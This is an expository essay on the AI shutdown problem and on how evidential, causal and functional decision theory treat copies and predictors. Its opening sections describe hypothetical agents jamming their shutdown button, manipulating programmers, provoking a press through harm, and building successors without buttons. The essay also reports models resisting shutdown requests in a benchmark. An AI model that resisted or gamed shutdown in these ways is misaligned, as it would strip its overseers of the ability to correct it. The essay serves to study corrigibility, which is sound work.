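# Functional decision theory, correlated copies and the AI shutdown button

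## The shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an AI agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, neither causes nor prevents the press, and otherwise pursues its goal well. This definition roughly follows the wording of Thornley (2024) in *The shutdown problem*. The problem goes back to Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), who in *Corrigibility* call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction. They chose the button because it gave them a small, formal model of one case of corrigibility, and did not expect anyone to fit real agents with such a button.

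The shutdown problem is as much a problem of decision theory as of engineering. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and values. Rival decision theories differ most over agents that others can copy, simulate or predict. In functional decision theory, one such theory, the agent chooses as if it determined the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Some designs for an agent with a shutdown button involve a similar supposition about the button, so they raise similar questions about copies.

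The shutdown problem arises with agents capable enough to disable the shutdown code, guard the button, talk the programmers out of pressing it, or build a second agent that has no button. Simple programs don't pose this problem. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which has no representation of the people who could switch it off and no way to stop them.

### Why an agent resists by default

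An agent maximises expected utility if it assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, weights each utility by how likely an action makes that outcome, and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose an agent sorts parcels in a warehouse overnight. A full night's work has utility 10, and a night on which someone presses the agent's shutdown button has utility 0. If the agent leaves the button alone, the chance of a press is one half, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 = 5. If it spends part of the night jamming the button, an uninterrupted night has utility 9 because the agent does less work, but the chance of a press falls to one tenth. Its expected utility is then 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so it jams the button.

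The agent has a reason to avoid shutdown because it sorts more parcels if it keeps running, even though nothing in this calculation refers to survival. Soares and colleagues, following Stephen Omohundro, hold that almost any utility function gives an agent such a reason. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Soares and colleagues think it is a mistake to rely on the obvious repair of subtracting penalties for jamming the button, deceiving the programmers, and so on. The agent still gains from staying on, so the penalties give it a reason to look for a way of influencing the programmers that falls outside the written definition of deception. They regard a system that runs such a search as badly built even if the search finds nothing.

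Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the case for this default needs more premises than its defenders supply. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and staying on can serve one of them without serving them all taken together. A request to stop is also evidence about the consequences of carrying on. Suppose the request raises the warehouse agent's estimate of the probability of a serious accident to 20 percent, and its utility function puts an accident at −100. Carrying on then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, against 0 for stopping, so the agent stops without any special design. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a related result, the Off-Switch Game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which an agent accepts shutdown because it is trying to maximise a human's utility and is unsure what that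 utility is.

These replies work only if the agent's utility function already includes the thing that worries the programmers. If the warehouse agent counts parcels and scores an accident at 0, carrying on is still worth 8 after the request, so the agent still has a reason to jam the button. In a harsher case from Soares and colleagues, programmers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The agent is uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it learns which do, but it resists anyone who tries to stop it handing them out. Thorstad criticises the use of the shutdown problem in arguments for existential catastrophe, and his demand for further premises there seems fair. The design problem remains, because people would most want a button for cases where they had got the utility function wrong.

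Current AI models mostly stop when told to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into the middle of recorded tasks for seven models and found overall non-compliance of 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 percent in three settings. Some models cited unfinished work even after they had verified that the request was genuine.

### The three-step model

Soares and colleagues reduce the situation to three steps. First, the agent takes an action, a1. It then observes whether the programmers press the button. Finally, it takes a second action, a2, and some of the possible second actions count as shutting down. For each possible first action, the agent assigns a probability to the button being pressed. It also has a utility function U(a1, o, a2), where o is its observation.

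The agent works backwards. For each first action and observation, it finds the second action that would maximise U. It then picks the first action with the highest expected utility, given those second actions. Any tampering with the button therefore happens at the first step, and whether the agent tampers depends on what it expects to gain at the end.

The programmers build U from two utility functions. U_N, for normal work, is their first attempt at writing down their own goals, and they do not trust it. U_S rewards shutting down. The model takes U_S as given, which Soares and colleagues admit is unrealistic. If the agent is halfway through a building project, it is not obvious whether shutting down means dropping the controls of the heavy machinery at once or spending days making the site safe. The simplest way to combine the two functions is to set U equal to U_N if nobody presses the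 button and to U_S if somebody does.

Soares and colleagues then list five things that the combined function should achieve:

1. The agent has a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent the press.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to get it pressed in some other way.
4. It has a reason to build helpers and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
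5. In every other respect it maximises U_N.

The list concerns an agent's reasons, so it is stricter than a list of behaviours would be. For example, an agent that would gain from jamming the button violates the second item even if it cannot reach the button. The fourth and fifth items are in tension, because making a successor obedient may take time and effort that would score higher under U_N if spent on something else. In 2015 Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five. *Corrigibility Transformation* presents a method that it claims meets the first three and the fifth, with an extension for the fourth.

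### How large the reward for shutting down should be

Suppose U_S gives the agent a fixed reward for shutting down after a press and less for carrying on. Any such pair of numbers meets the first item on the list. The size of the reward still matters, because the agent compares it with what it would get from normal work.

At the first step, the warehouse agent could also have a third option, seeking the press, for example by dropping parcels to provoke a supervisor into pressing the button. Like jamming, this loses one unit of work, but it raises the chance of a press to nine tenths. The expected utilities of the options for three sizes of reward are as follows.

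| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Jam the button | Seek the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent jams the button when the reward is 0 and provokes the supervisor when the reward is 20. It does its work only with the middle reward.

Soares and colleagues prove both failures in general. Their Theorem 1 concerns an action that lowers the value of the agent's normal work and makes a press less likely. The agent prefers this action to the harmless default if the reward is below a certain threshold. The threshold is V − (L × q)/d, where V is the value of normal work after the tampering, L is the value lost by tampering, q is the default chance of no press, and d is the drop in the chance of a press. For the warehouse agent, that is 9 − (1 × 0.5)/0.4 = 7.75. Theorem 2 gives the corresponding result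 for actions that lower the value of normal work but make a press more likely, and the warehouse agent seeks the press once the reward exceeds 10.25.

Soares and colleagues consider the second failure, in which an agent seeks its own shutdown, potentially very dangerous, even though the agent ends up switched off. People press the button when the agent misbehaves, so an agent that cannot reach the button has a reason to do harm until they press it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) nevertheless proposes giving an agent a shutdown goal on purpose, as a failsafe on top of other safety measures, and concedes that the agent might find some terrible way of reaching it, such as blowing up the world. Thorstad leaves the condition against seeking shutdown out of his own statement of the problem, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe might do well to encourage its shutdown. That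 is reasonable for an agent that can reliably tell when it is dangerous, but an agent that seeks shutdown for the high utility it brings has no such ability.

The reward can therefore be neither too high nor too low. Soares and colleagues set it equal to the most utility that the agent could get if nobody pressed the button, which is 10 for the warehouse agent. If tampering reduces the agent's utility by 1, any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 is safe. The safe range shrinks to about 9.78–10.03 if the reduction is only 0.1, and to exactly 10 if there is no reduction.

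A shutdown reward that the programmers fix in advance will not stay balanced for long, either. If a faster conveyor raises the value of a full night's work in the warehouse to 20 while the reward stays at 10, leaving the button alone gives 15 and jamming it gives 18.1. If instead a breakdown cuts the value of the night's work to 4, leaving the button alone gives 7 and seeking the press gives 9.3. Soares and colleagues make the same point with an agent that wins the lottery and so gains a reason to avoid shutdown. Their next attempt is utility indifference, which adds correction terms to the utility function so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button.

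Thornley shows that the problem extends beyond this particular way of combining two functions. He considers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it, where the three actions differ only in how likely they make the press. Under six conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and does not mind tampering in itself, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers it pressed will reliably try to cause it. Thornley also gives an example in which an agent can rarely be indifferent. The agent discovers facts, and he compares six short runs, in which it finds from zero to five facts, with six long runs that yield the same numbers. If the agent has complete and consistent preferences, and prefers more facts to fewer among runs of equal length, it can be indifferent in at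 most 6 of the 36 pairings of a short run with a long one. In at least 30 pairings, then, it has something to gain from influencing the button.

### Reading a barometer and moving its needle

Utility indifference and most later designs require the agent to consider what it would expect if the button were pressed and if it were not. There are two ways to do this, and they can give different answers.

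Low air pressure pushes a barometer's needle down and also brings storms, but the needle has no effect on the weather. Suppose pressure is low on 300 days out of 1,000. The needle drops on 270 of those days, and by error on 70 of the other 700. A storm follows on 80 percent of low-pressure days and 10 percent of the others, regardless of the needle's position. The needle therefore drops on 340 days, and about 223 of them bring a storm, so for someone who sees a low needle, the chance of a storm is about 66 percent. Someone who pushes the needle down with a finger learns nothing about the pressure, so the chance of a storm is still 31 percent, the average across all days.

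Revising one's beliefs after seeing the low needle is conditioning. The observation is evidence about the causes of the event as well as its effects. Pushing the needle is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and leaves its causes as they were. The usual notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is do(X = x). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes an intervention as breaking the arrows that lead into a variable, which means replacing the rule that normally fixes the variable's value with the chosen value and keeping every other rule.

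Moving a barometer's dial by hand can show whether the dial causes storms only if the setting is chosen independently of the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* considers an experimenter who checks the air pressure and then freely sets the dial to match. The dial reading still correlates with storms, even though the experimenter set it and it doesn't cause them.

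Like the needle, a shutdown button has causes of its own. Programmers tend to press it when they see something go wrong, so an agent that conditions on "nobody pressed the button" becomes more confident that the work went well. An agent that intervenes, by supposing that the button is held in the off position, has no such reason for confidence. Soares and colleagues suggest that this second, counterfactual kind of reasoning might fix some of the faults of utility indifference, but they leave the details to later work.

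An agent can suppose that it chooses one way or the other and ask what would follow. It can also make suppositions about the button, as in a proposal with two subagents that plan as if someone had set the button from outside. In either case, there may be more than one thing to set. Developers might run the agent many times in a test environment with a simulated button before they connect the physical one, and a programmer deciding whether to press the button might be acting on a forecast of what the agent is about to do. Moving the needle of one barometer by hand doesn't move the needles of others. Under functional decision theory, an agent's decision is different, because its copies run the same procedure and will decide the same way. A one-sentence suggestion in a forum discussion would extend this treatment to the button, so that the agent supposes every simulated button is set along with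 the real one. Whether this makes sense depends on what links a decision to its copies, and on whether anything similar links a button to its simulations.

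## How causal, evidential and functional decision theory treat copies

An agent choosing between two acts has to imagine taking each one and decide what else would change. If a copy of the agent faces the same choice in another room, for example, the agent can imagine the copy's choice changing with its own or staying the same. Evidential decision theory (EDT), causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) differ over what to change and what to hold fixed. Under all three, the agent takes the act with the highest expected utility.

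### What each theory holds fixed

An EDT agent conditions on its act, as someone might condition on a low barometer reading, so anything that correlates with the act changes too, whatever the reason for the correlation. A CDT agent intervenes on its act, like someone pushing the barometer's needle down with a finger, so only the effects of the act change. An FDT agent intervenes on the output of its decision function, the procedure that maps its beliefs and goals to an act. This changes the agent's own act and everything else that depends on the same output, such as the acts of its copies and the forecast of anyone who has worked out what the function returns.

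Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put the three theories into formulas. If the agent has observed nothing that bears on the choice, it picks the act a that maximises:

- EDT: E(V | ACT = a)
- CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a))
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | ...) is its expected value under the supposition after the bar. ACT is the variable for the agent's physical action. The supposition is an ordinary "given that" in the EDT formula and an intervention in the CDT and FDT formulas. P stands for the agent's probabilities and x for its observations. G is a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. A CDT agent needs a graph with only causal arrows, while an FDT agent's graph also has arrows for logical dependence, such as the dependence of a correct forecast on the function it forecasts.

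The variable FDT(P, G, x) in the agent's model of the world stands for the output of the FDT procedure given P, G and x, which the agent doesn't know until it has finished deciding. The model therefore contains a variable for the result of the calculation that uses the model. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as harmless, because a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

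The three theories agree in most everyday choices, because the act correlates only with things it causes. They can disagree when copies or predictors are involved, because the act then also correlates with things it doesn't cause, such as a copy's choice or an earlier prediction.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Two players who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, she receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Each player cares only about her own money, and both know that they reason identically.

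Under CDT, a player assigns some probability p to her twin cooperating, and p stays the same whichever act she considers. Her expected payoff from cooperating is $1,000,000p. Her expected payoff from defecting is $1,001,000p + $1,000(1 − p), which equals $1,000,000p + $1,000. Defecting is therefore $1,000 better for every value of p. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets $1,000.

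Under EDT, a player who conditions on either act becomes sure that her twin does the same, so she compares $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection and cooperates. An FDT player compares the same two amounts, but she reaches them by supposing that the function she is computing returns "cooperate" or "defect". Her twin computes that function too, so both acts change together. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, in which the behaviour of two systems depends on the same function even if neither system affects the other.

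The twins don't have to match perfectly for an EDT player to cooperate. If the other player makes the same choice with probability r, she values cooperating at 1,000,000r and defecting at 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r, so she cooperates once r exceeds 50.05 percent, whatever the source of the correlation. An FDT player would defect if the two matched only because they grew up in the same town and had nothing in common in how they decide. It is harder to say how alike two procedures must be to count as the same function.

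### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of Newcomb's problem in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a transparent box A contains $1,000 and an opaque box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take box B alone or both boxes. A predictor who has been right 99 percent of the time put the million in box B only if she expected the player to take box B alone. She has already made her prediction and left.

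An EDT player who conditions on taking one box becomes 99 percent confident that box B is full, which makes one box worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she conditions on taking both, her confidence that box B is full drops to 1 percent, so both boxes are worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the EDT player's one-box figure, evidently a slip, since they give $990,000 for the same sum under FDT.)

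A CDT player's graph has arrows from her predisposition to her act and to the prediction, from the prediction to box B, and from both her act and box B to the payoff. When she intervenes on her act, she cuts the arrow from her predisposition to it, so her choice doesn't affect the contents of box B. If the chance that box B is full is p, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000p on average, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. She therefore takes both, and because the predictor usually foresees this, she usually leaves with $1,000.

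In an FDT player's graph, her decision function takes the place of the predisposition in the CDT player's graph. She intervenes on this function instead of on her act, which changes both the act and the prediction. If the function returns "one box", she takes one box and box B is 99 percent likely to be full. If it returns "two boxes", she takes both and box B is 99 percent likely to be empty. Her expected payoff is $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so she takes one. In her view, the predictor models her decision function well enough that imagining a different output means imagining a different prediction. She doesn't believe that her choice sends a signal back in time.

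The calculations resemble those for the twins because the two problems have the same structure, as David Lewis showed in 1979. The predictor's model of the player corresponds to the twin in the other room.

### The smoking lesion

EDT and FDT players make the same choices in both of these problems, but they choose differently in the smoking lesion problem. In its imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Instead, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99 percent of those who have it a fatal cancer, which only 1 percent of other people get. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding death from cancer at $1,000,000.

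In Yudkowsky and Soares's model of an EDT agent, smoking indicates the lesion and refraining indicates its absence. As in Newcomb's problem, refraining is worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, so the agent refrains, although this doesn't improve its health. A CDT agent treats the chance of a lesion as the same whether or not it smokes. If that chance is one half, refraining is worth $500,000 and smoking $501,000, so the agent smokes.

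An FDT agent smokes too. The lesion doesn't contain a model of the agent or compute its decision function, so the graph has no arrow from the function's output to the cancer. In the full model, the agent doesn't know whether it has the lesion, and the lesion affects how much it likes smoking and therefore which function it runs. The output it is considering controls its act only if it has the lesion, so the advantage of smoking is $1,000 times the chance of a lesion, or $500 if that chance is one half.

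Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish the predictor in Newcomb's problem from the lesion in the smoking lesion problem in terms that a causal theorist can accept. If a CDT agent could commit itself to taking one box before the predictor makes her prediction, it would do so, because the commitment would cause her to fill the box. It would decline to commit itself to not smoking, because that wouldn't affect whether it gets cancer.

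Defenders of EDT answer the smoking case with the tickle defence. An agent that notices its craving for a cigarette already has the evidence about the lesion, so it learns nothing more by smoking. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that deliberation, properly understood, can break such correlations and bring EDT into line with CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion problem badly confused and recommend dropping it. In a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so smoking could not correlate with the lesion.

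XOR blackmail is a better test. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) uses it because the agent knows its own desires and the tickle defence doesn't apply. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in exactly two cases: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. Once she has the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that there are no termites, so an EDT homeowner pays.

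Suppose the chance of termites is one in ten. A homeowner who always pays receives the letter only when she has no termites, and she loses $100,900 on average. One who always refuses receives it only when she has termites, and she loses $100,000 on average. CDT and FDT homeowners both refuse. The FDT homeowner's decision affects whether the predictor sends the letter, but not whether she has termites. The correlation that leads the EDT homeowner to pay comes from how the predictor chooses when to send the letter.

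### Whether Newcomb's problem is fair

Causal theorists, including the philosopher James Joyce, accept that people who take one box usually leave richer, but deny that this makes the choice rational. By the time the player chooses, box B is already full or empty, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way. On this view, one-boxers do better because the predictor fills box B for people it expects to choose irrationally.

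Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, develops this defence by distinguishing doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. The typical one-boxer has $1,001,000 in front of her and leaves $1,000 of it, while the typical two-boxer has only $1,000 and takes it all. Wells also constructs a different problem in which, he argues, an appeal to who ends up richer succeeds against EDT.

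Other arguments also support taking both boxes. Pruss (2025) considers a rule under which the player first updates on having made a choice and then asks what difference the choice caused. A player who learns that she took both boxes infers that box B was probably empty, so taking both gained her $1,000 over taking one. If she learns that she took one box, she infers that she gave up $1,000. *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, discusses an argument by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour that people who regard their choices as up to them should treat those choices as interventions, and so as uncorrelated with anything the choices don't affect. This assumes that the player's choice is independent of the prediction, which she has reason to doubt if the predictor has studied her.

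Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the argument about the extra $1,000 already assumes CDT's way of imagining alternatives, because it holds the prediction fixed while the choice changes. If the player instead imagines the prediction changing with her choice, taking both boxes leaves her worse off. They also deny that the problem punishes rationality. They imagine a predictor who rewards only agents that always take whichever act comes first in the alphabet. That predictor is unfair because she pays for the procedure that produces the choice, whereas Newcomb's predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, for whatever reason.

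This gives them a rough definition of a fair problem as one where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They claim that FDT matches or beats its rivals in every fair problem they have found, but they admit that they have no exact definition. One of their own examples shows the difficulty, in which someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while a CDT agent may win, even though the punishment depends only on the act.

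The philosopher Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the definition settles nothing. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the outcome also depends on what is in box B, which the player cannot control. An evidential theorist will read "depends" in terms of evidence and find that EDT often wins. Schwarz is right, because each side has a reading of "depends" that favours its own theory, and counting dollars cannot show which reading is correct.

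Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT agents seem to do worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values existing even in misery, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and used FDT. FDT treats both choices as outputs of the same function, which is the reasoning that helps the twins. If that function returned "no children", he would probably not exist. He therefore has children and is miserable, although nothing he does now could prevent his own birth. A CDT agent in his place stays childless and has a better life.

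Soares and Levinstein look for cases in which intuitions are less evenly split. In Death in Damascus, Death tells a woman that he will come for her tomorrow. He has already predicted, perfectly, whether she will stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and will wait in that city. She values her life at $1,000. If she follows CDT and is 90 percent sure that she will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. But as she becomes more inclined to flee, she gains evidence that Death will be in Aleppo, which makes staying look better. Her beliefs settle only when she gives staying a probability of 50.05 percent. An FDT agent expects to meet Death whichever city she chooses, so she stays and saves the dollar.

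Yudkowsky and Soares add the option to pay $1 for a truly random coin, which even Death cannot predict. Letting the coin decide would give the agent an even chance of survival. A CDT agent turns it down because she calculates that she already has about an even chance, even though she knows that Death will find her without the coin. This looks like a serious mistake, even without comparing her with luckier people. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) made the case for FDT in *The Journal of Philosophy*. Schwarz maintains that most causal theorists would not accept that CDT goes wrong in such cases.

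FDT requires an agent to suppose mathematical falsehoods. If the function returns "one box", then "the function returns two boxes" is mathematically false, and Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, including that box B is full and that it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by taking the graph G as given, and they call finding such graphs perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They also answer that a CDT agent in a deterministic world has to imagine acts it was never going to take. CDT does have trouble with determinism. Adam Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2022) poses a dilemma about it for causal theorists, and Fusco replies in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. But the two difficulties are not equal, because supposing that one person acted differently does not contradict mathematics.

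Part of the dispute may be about what a decision theory is for. The online critique *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* holds that decision theories are about which choices are rational, not how to program an AI. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* finds the debate at an impasse and proposes reading FDT as a theory of commitment. Schwarz also distinguishes the rational choice from the rule an engineer would build into an agent to make it do well over its lifetime. He grants that a purely selfish agent might do better with FDT in a world like ours. For the design of a shutdown button, the relevant question is which rule to build into the agent.

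Even then, an engineer doesn't have to choose FDT. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others. When each twin in the prisoner's dilemma values the other's money as much as her own, cooperating is worth $2,000,000 and defecting $1,001,000 if the other cooperates, while cooperating is worth $1,001,000 and defecting $2,000 if the other defects. A CDT player therefore cooperates, without reasoning about shared functions. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

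### How the predictor makes the prediction

Two papers from 2026 examine how the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes her prediction. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) imagines a policymaker who could set the decision theory of a whole population and wants people to end up with the most money on average. The predictor might use only facts such as age, sex and education. She might also use signs of how people decide, such as eye movements or neural activity, in which case changing people's decision theory would change her predictions.

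Let Δ be the amount by which switching everyone from EDT to CDT raises the chance that the predictor expects two boxes. Sjölander shows that CDT does better than EDT only if Δ is smaller than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001 for prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. Two-boxers do better if the predictor bases her prediction only on age and education, because Δ is then 0, but one-boxers do better if she remains 99 percent accurate after the switch, which makes Δ 0.98.

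An FDT player applies nearly the same test to her own decision. She takes one box if the output "one box" raises the chance of a full box by more than 0.001, because the expected gain from the $1,000,000 then exceeds the $1,000 she would leave behind. If the predictor goes only by age and education, she takes both boxes. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects that FDT's followers would fail to take one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem. By Sjölander's measure, taking both boxes is the better policy in at least some of those versions, which weakens the objection.

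The statistician Radford Neal defends CDT with a similar division of cases in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). He describes predictors who could exist today, using statistical patterns in people's histories and measurements. They need not be very accurate, since with these prizes an EDT player takes one box once accuracy exceeds 50.05 percent. Neal argues that taking both boxes against them is rational. He also argues that near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the player's thoughts. If a good enough simulation is conscious, a player cannot tell whether she is the real one or the simulated one, and then a CDT player also takes one box.

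Suppose the player gives herself an even chance of being the simulation and cares about what the real player takes home. If she is the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B, which contributes $500,000 to the expected value. If she is the real player, taking both boxes gains $1,000, which contributes only $500. This argument for taking one box requires only that she be unsure whether she is the simulation, not that her causal graph include arrows for logical dependence. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* reports that many defenders of FDT have made the same argument. Neal adds that if the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, the player may do best to choose at random.

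Neal's version of CDT therefore leads to many of the same choices as FDT. Each recommends taking both boxes when the predictor relies on statistics about other people, and one box when the predictor simulates the player. They differ on the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which Neal recommends defecting. A simulated player's choice causes the predictor to fill the box, but neither twin's choice affects what the other does, so under CDT a selfish player would defect even if she could not tell which twin she was.

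## When two systems make the same decision

FDT relies on subjunctive dependence, the relation that links the twins in the prisoner's dilemma. To use it, an agent needs a way to tell when two systems depend on the same function, and a way to imagine that function returning a different output.

### Calculators, a scribe and a coincidence

Yudkowsky and Soares introduce the relation with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both work properly, though their designs may differ, and both add 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 too, although neither calculator affects the other. The match doesn't require a shared history, because a calculator built by aliens who discovered arithmetic on their own would also show 7336.

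A scribe in Paris writes down the output of a calculator. What she writes depends causally on the calculator, and also subjunctively, because she would write something else if the output were different. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are not subjunctively dependent, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

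The same test applies to other players. A program that always cooperates makes the same choice as an agent that cooperates, but it would have cooperated even if the agent's function had returned "defect". A selfish FDT agent therefore defects against it.

If a predictor's model of the agent is imperfect, or the agent is partly random, the dependence is weaker but doesn't disappear. Similarly, a cosmic ray might have struck one calculator's circuits, but its display is still good evidence about the other's. Whether the dependence is strong enough to change the agent's decision depends on the stakes. Suppose an agent assigns probability q to the other player computing the same function, and assumes that otherwise the other player's act doesn't depend on its own. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent cooperates if q exceeds 0.001, because it gives up $1,000 for a chance of $1,000,000. The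 amounts, and so the threshold, are the same for taking one box in Newcomb's problem. If cooperating cost a player $1 and gave the other $3, q would have to exceed one third.

Randomness can also come from the function itself. If the function returns "cooperate with probability 0.9" and each twin draws her own random number, they both cooperate 81 percent of the time, both defect 1 percent of the time, and act differently the other 18 percent. If they instead use the same pseudorandom generator (a program whose output only looks random) and start it from the same value, they always act alike.

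### The argument for treating a copy's choice as one's own

The case for cooperating with a copy has four premises:

1. An agent's choice is the output of a decision function for a given input, which consists of its beliefs, goals and observations.
2. The copy computes the same function on the same input.
3. A function has only one output for each input.
4. When an agent compares its options, it should imagine changes in everything that depends on its function's output, and should not imagine the function returning different outputs in different places.

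It follows that the agent should evaluate each option as if its copy chose that option too.

Premise 1 is true of a deterministic computer program almost by definition, but it is harder to apply to people. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Kocurek points out that most agents cannot observe their own decision process, so they don't know which function they compute.

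Premise 2 is stricter than it looks. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the agent's observations are part of the function's input, so an agent that observes something new intervenes on a different variable. Even a copy that sees a different room number on its door has a different input. The agent therefore has to assume that such differences don't affect the choice. This is usually reasonable, but not if the copy has received news that bears on the choice.

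Premise 3 is true of functions by definition and of machines only approximately, since hardware can fail.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 4. Yudkowsky and Soares defend it by describing what a CDT agent imagines instead. Suppose the agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, against a predictor who never errs, and leaves with $1,000. If asked what would have happened had it taken one box, it answers that it would have left with nothing, which means it is imagining that an infallible predictor made a mistake. Schwarz denies that CDT requires an agent to imagine anything impossible. In his view, an agent that imagines taking one box just imagines its decision function returning "one box". A twin who imagines cooperating would then be imagining that she differs from her twin in this one choice.

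That case is possible, but the player knows she is not in it. Premise 4 is therefore a claim about which imagined cases should guide a choice, and the other premises don't establish it. An agent can be certain that its copy will make the same choice and still follow CDT. But if the goal is to build agents that get good results, it is hard to see why an agent should ignore a match it is certain of.

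### Supposing that a fixed function returns something else

Premises 3 and 4 together require the mathematically false suppositions that Schwarz objects to. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible supposition a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles as FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, he arrives at either a contradiction, as Schwarz does, or a world without atoms or electrons, and neither helps an agent decide how many boxes to take.

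Schwarz also worries that an agent's probabilities could contradict each other when it supposes that its function returns "two boxes". The agent presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which may entail that the function returns "one box". Another of Schwarz's worries is that the function's answers to other problems might change under the supposition. The agent may then choose an act in one problem because a different act would have good results in another.

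Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a particular forecast would change with its output. The comparison with mathematicians is fair while the agent doesn't yet know its output. It fails if the agent can prove what it will do before it has finished comparing its options, because considering the other options would then mean supposing something it knows to be false.

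Kocurek, himself a causal theorist, argues that most agents can avoid impossible suppositions. "My decision function" can mean one particular function or whichever function I happen to use. Similarly, if 7 won a lottery, the winning number could have been even, although 7 itself could not. An agent that supposes "whichever function I use returns 'one box'" is supposing that it might have had a different function, which is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares rejected a similar variant because the agent would still have to imagine predictors of its actual function predicting something else. That objection seems weak when the predictor has studied the agent, because she would have made a different forecast about an agent with a different function.

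Kocurek finds that this reading gives FDT's recommendations in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion problem and Death in Damascus, but none of these problems involves a copy. The reading still works if a developer installed two copies from one file, because a different file would have given both copies a different function. If two civilisations had written the same program independently, one program could have been different while the other stayed the same, and only the impossible supposition would link them. Kocurek also accepts that an agent may need impossible suppositions if it is certain which function it uses, as an AI system with access to its own source code might be.

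For those cases, he groups the existing accounts of counterpossibles into three families. Some philosophers rank impossible worlds by their similarity to the actual one. Others add mathematical facts to causal graphs, much as Yudkowsky and Soares do. The third family, which Kocurek favours, treats an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean. This answers Schwarz's worry about probabilities, because the agent can suppose a contradiction in its own terms while the theorist describing it uses ordinary logic. But someone still has to say which changes of meaning are reasonable, so the approach doesn't yet determine which forecasts change with the agent's output. Kocurek suggests that artificial agents might learn from training which graphs work best.

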